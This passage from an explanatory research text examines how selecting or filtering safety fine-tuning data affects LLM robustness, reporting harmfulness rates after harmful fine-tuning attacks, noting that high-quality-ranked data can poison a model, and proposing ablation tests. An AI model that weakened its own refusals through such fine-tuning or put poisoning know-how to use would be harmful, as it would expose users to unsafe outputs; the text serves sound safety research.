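Here $w$ holds the weights of the safety examples, and $\theta^*(w)$ is the model trained on the weighted examples. Subtracting $\alpha \nabla h$ imitates one step of training on harmful data, and $f$ is the loss on a validation set after that step. An example gains weight if it helps the model do well on the validation set after the harmful step.

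On average, models trained on the selected examples had a harmfulness rate 3.5 points lower after an attack than models trained on a random selection. The advantage over using all the safety data was only 0.5 points, but training was 2.46 times as fast, so the main benefit is speed. The refusals also remained fragile. With 5,000 safety examples, the harmfulness rate after an attack was 61% for the selected examples and 65% for random ones.

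### Testing predictions about safety

A quality score can't replace any of these measurements. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* that examples ranked high for quality can still weaken a model's safety.

Gradient scores are more relevant, but they are still predictions, and testing them requires removing the flagged examples and retraining. As with SEAL, the gain should exceed that from removing examples at random, and SafeTulu's did. A stricter test would compare against random removal at the same rate within each subset. SafeTulu lost 41% of WildGuardMix but only 8% of NuminaMath, so some of its advantage may come from the changed balance between subsets. If random removal at those rates worked just as well, the scores for individual examples would have added nothing.

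The prediction should also hold for models that played no part in the scoring. Reddy and colleagues offer encouraging evidence, since they computed the scores with a small Qwen model and the filtered data also helped Llama and Olmo. However, they used only one target set and tested only general safety. Repeating the work with harmful responses from another source and testing on types of harm the target doesn't cover would show whether the filter finds a general weakness or only examples related to SafeRLHF.

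A claim about how a particular kind of data affects safety needs its own experiment. To test whether failed Python programs weaken refusals, a researcher could remove only the NuminaMath solutions that contain them and retrain with several seeds. The researcher could then compare these models with ones retrained after removing the same number of solutions, of similar length, in which the program ran correctly.
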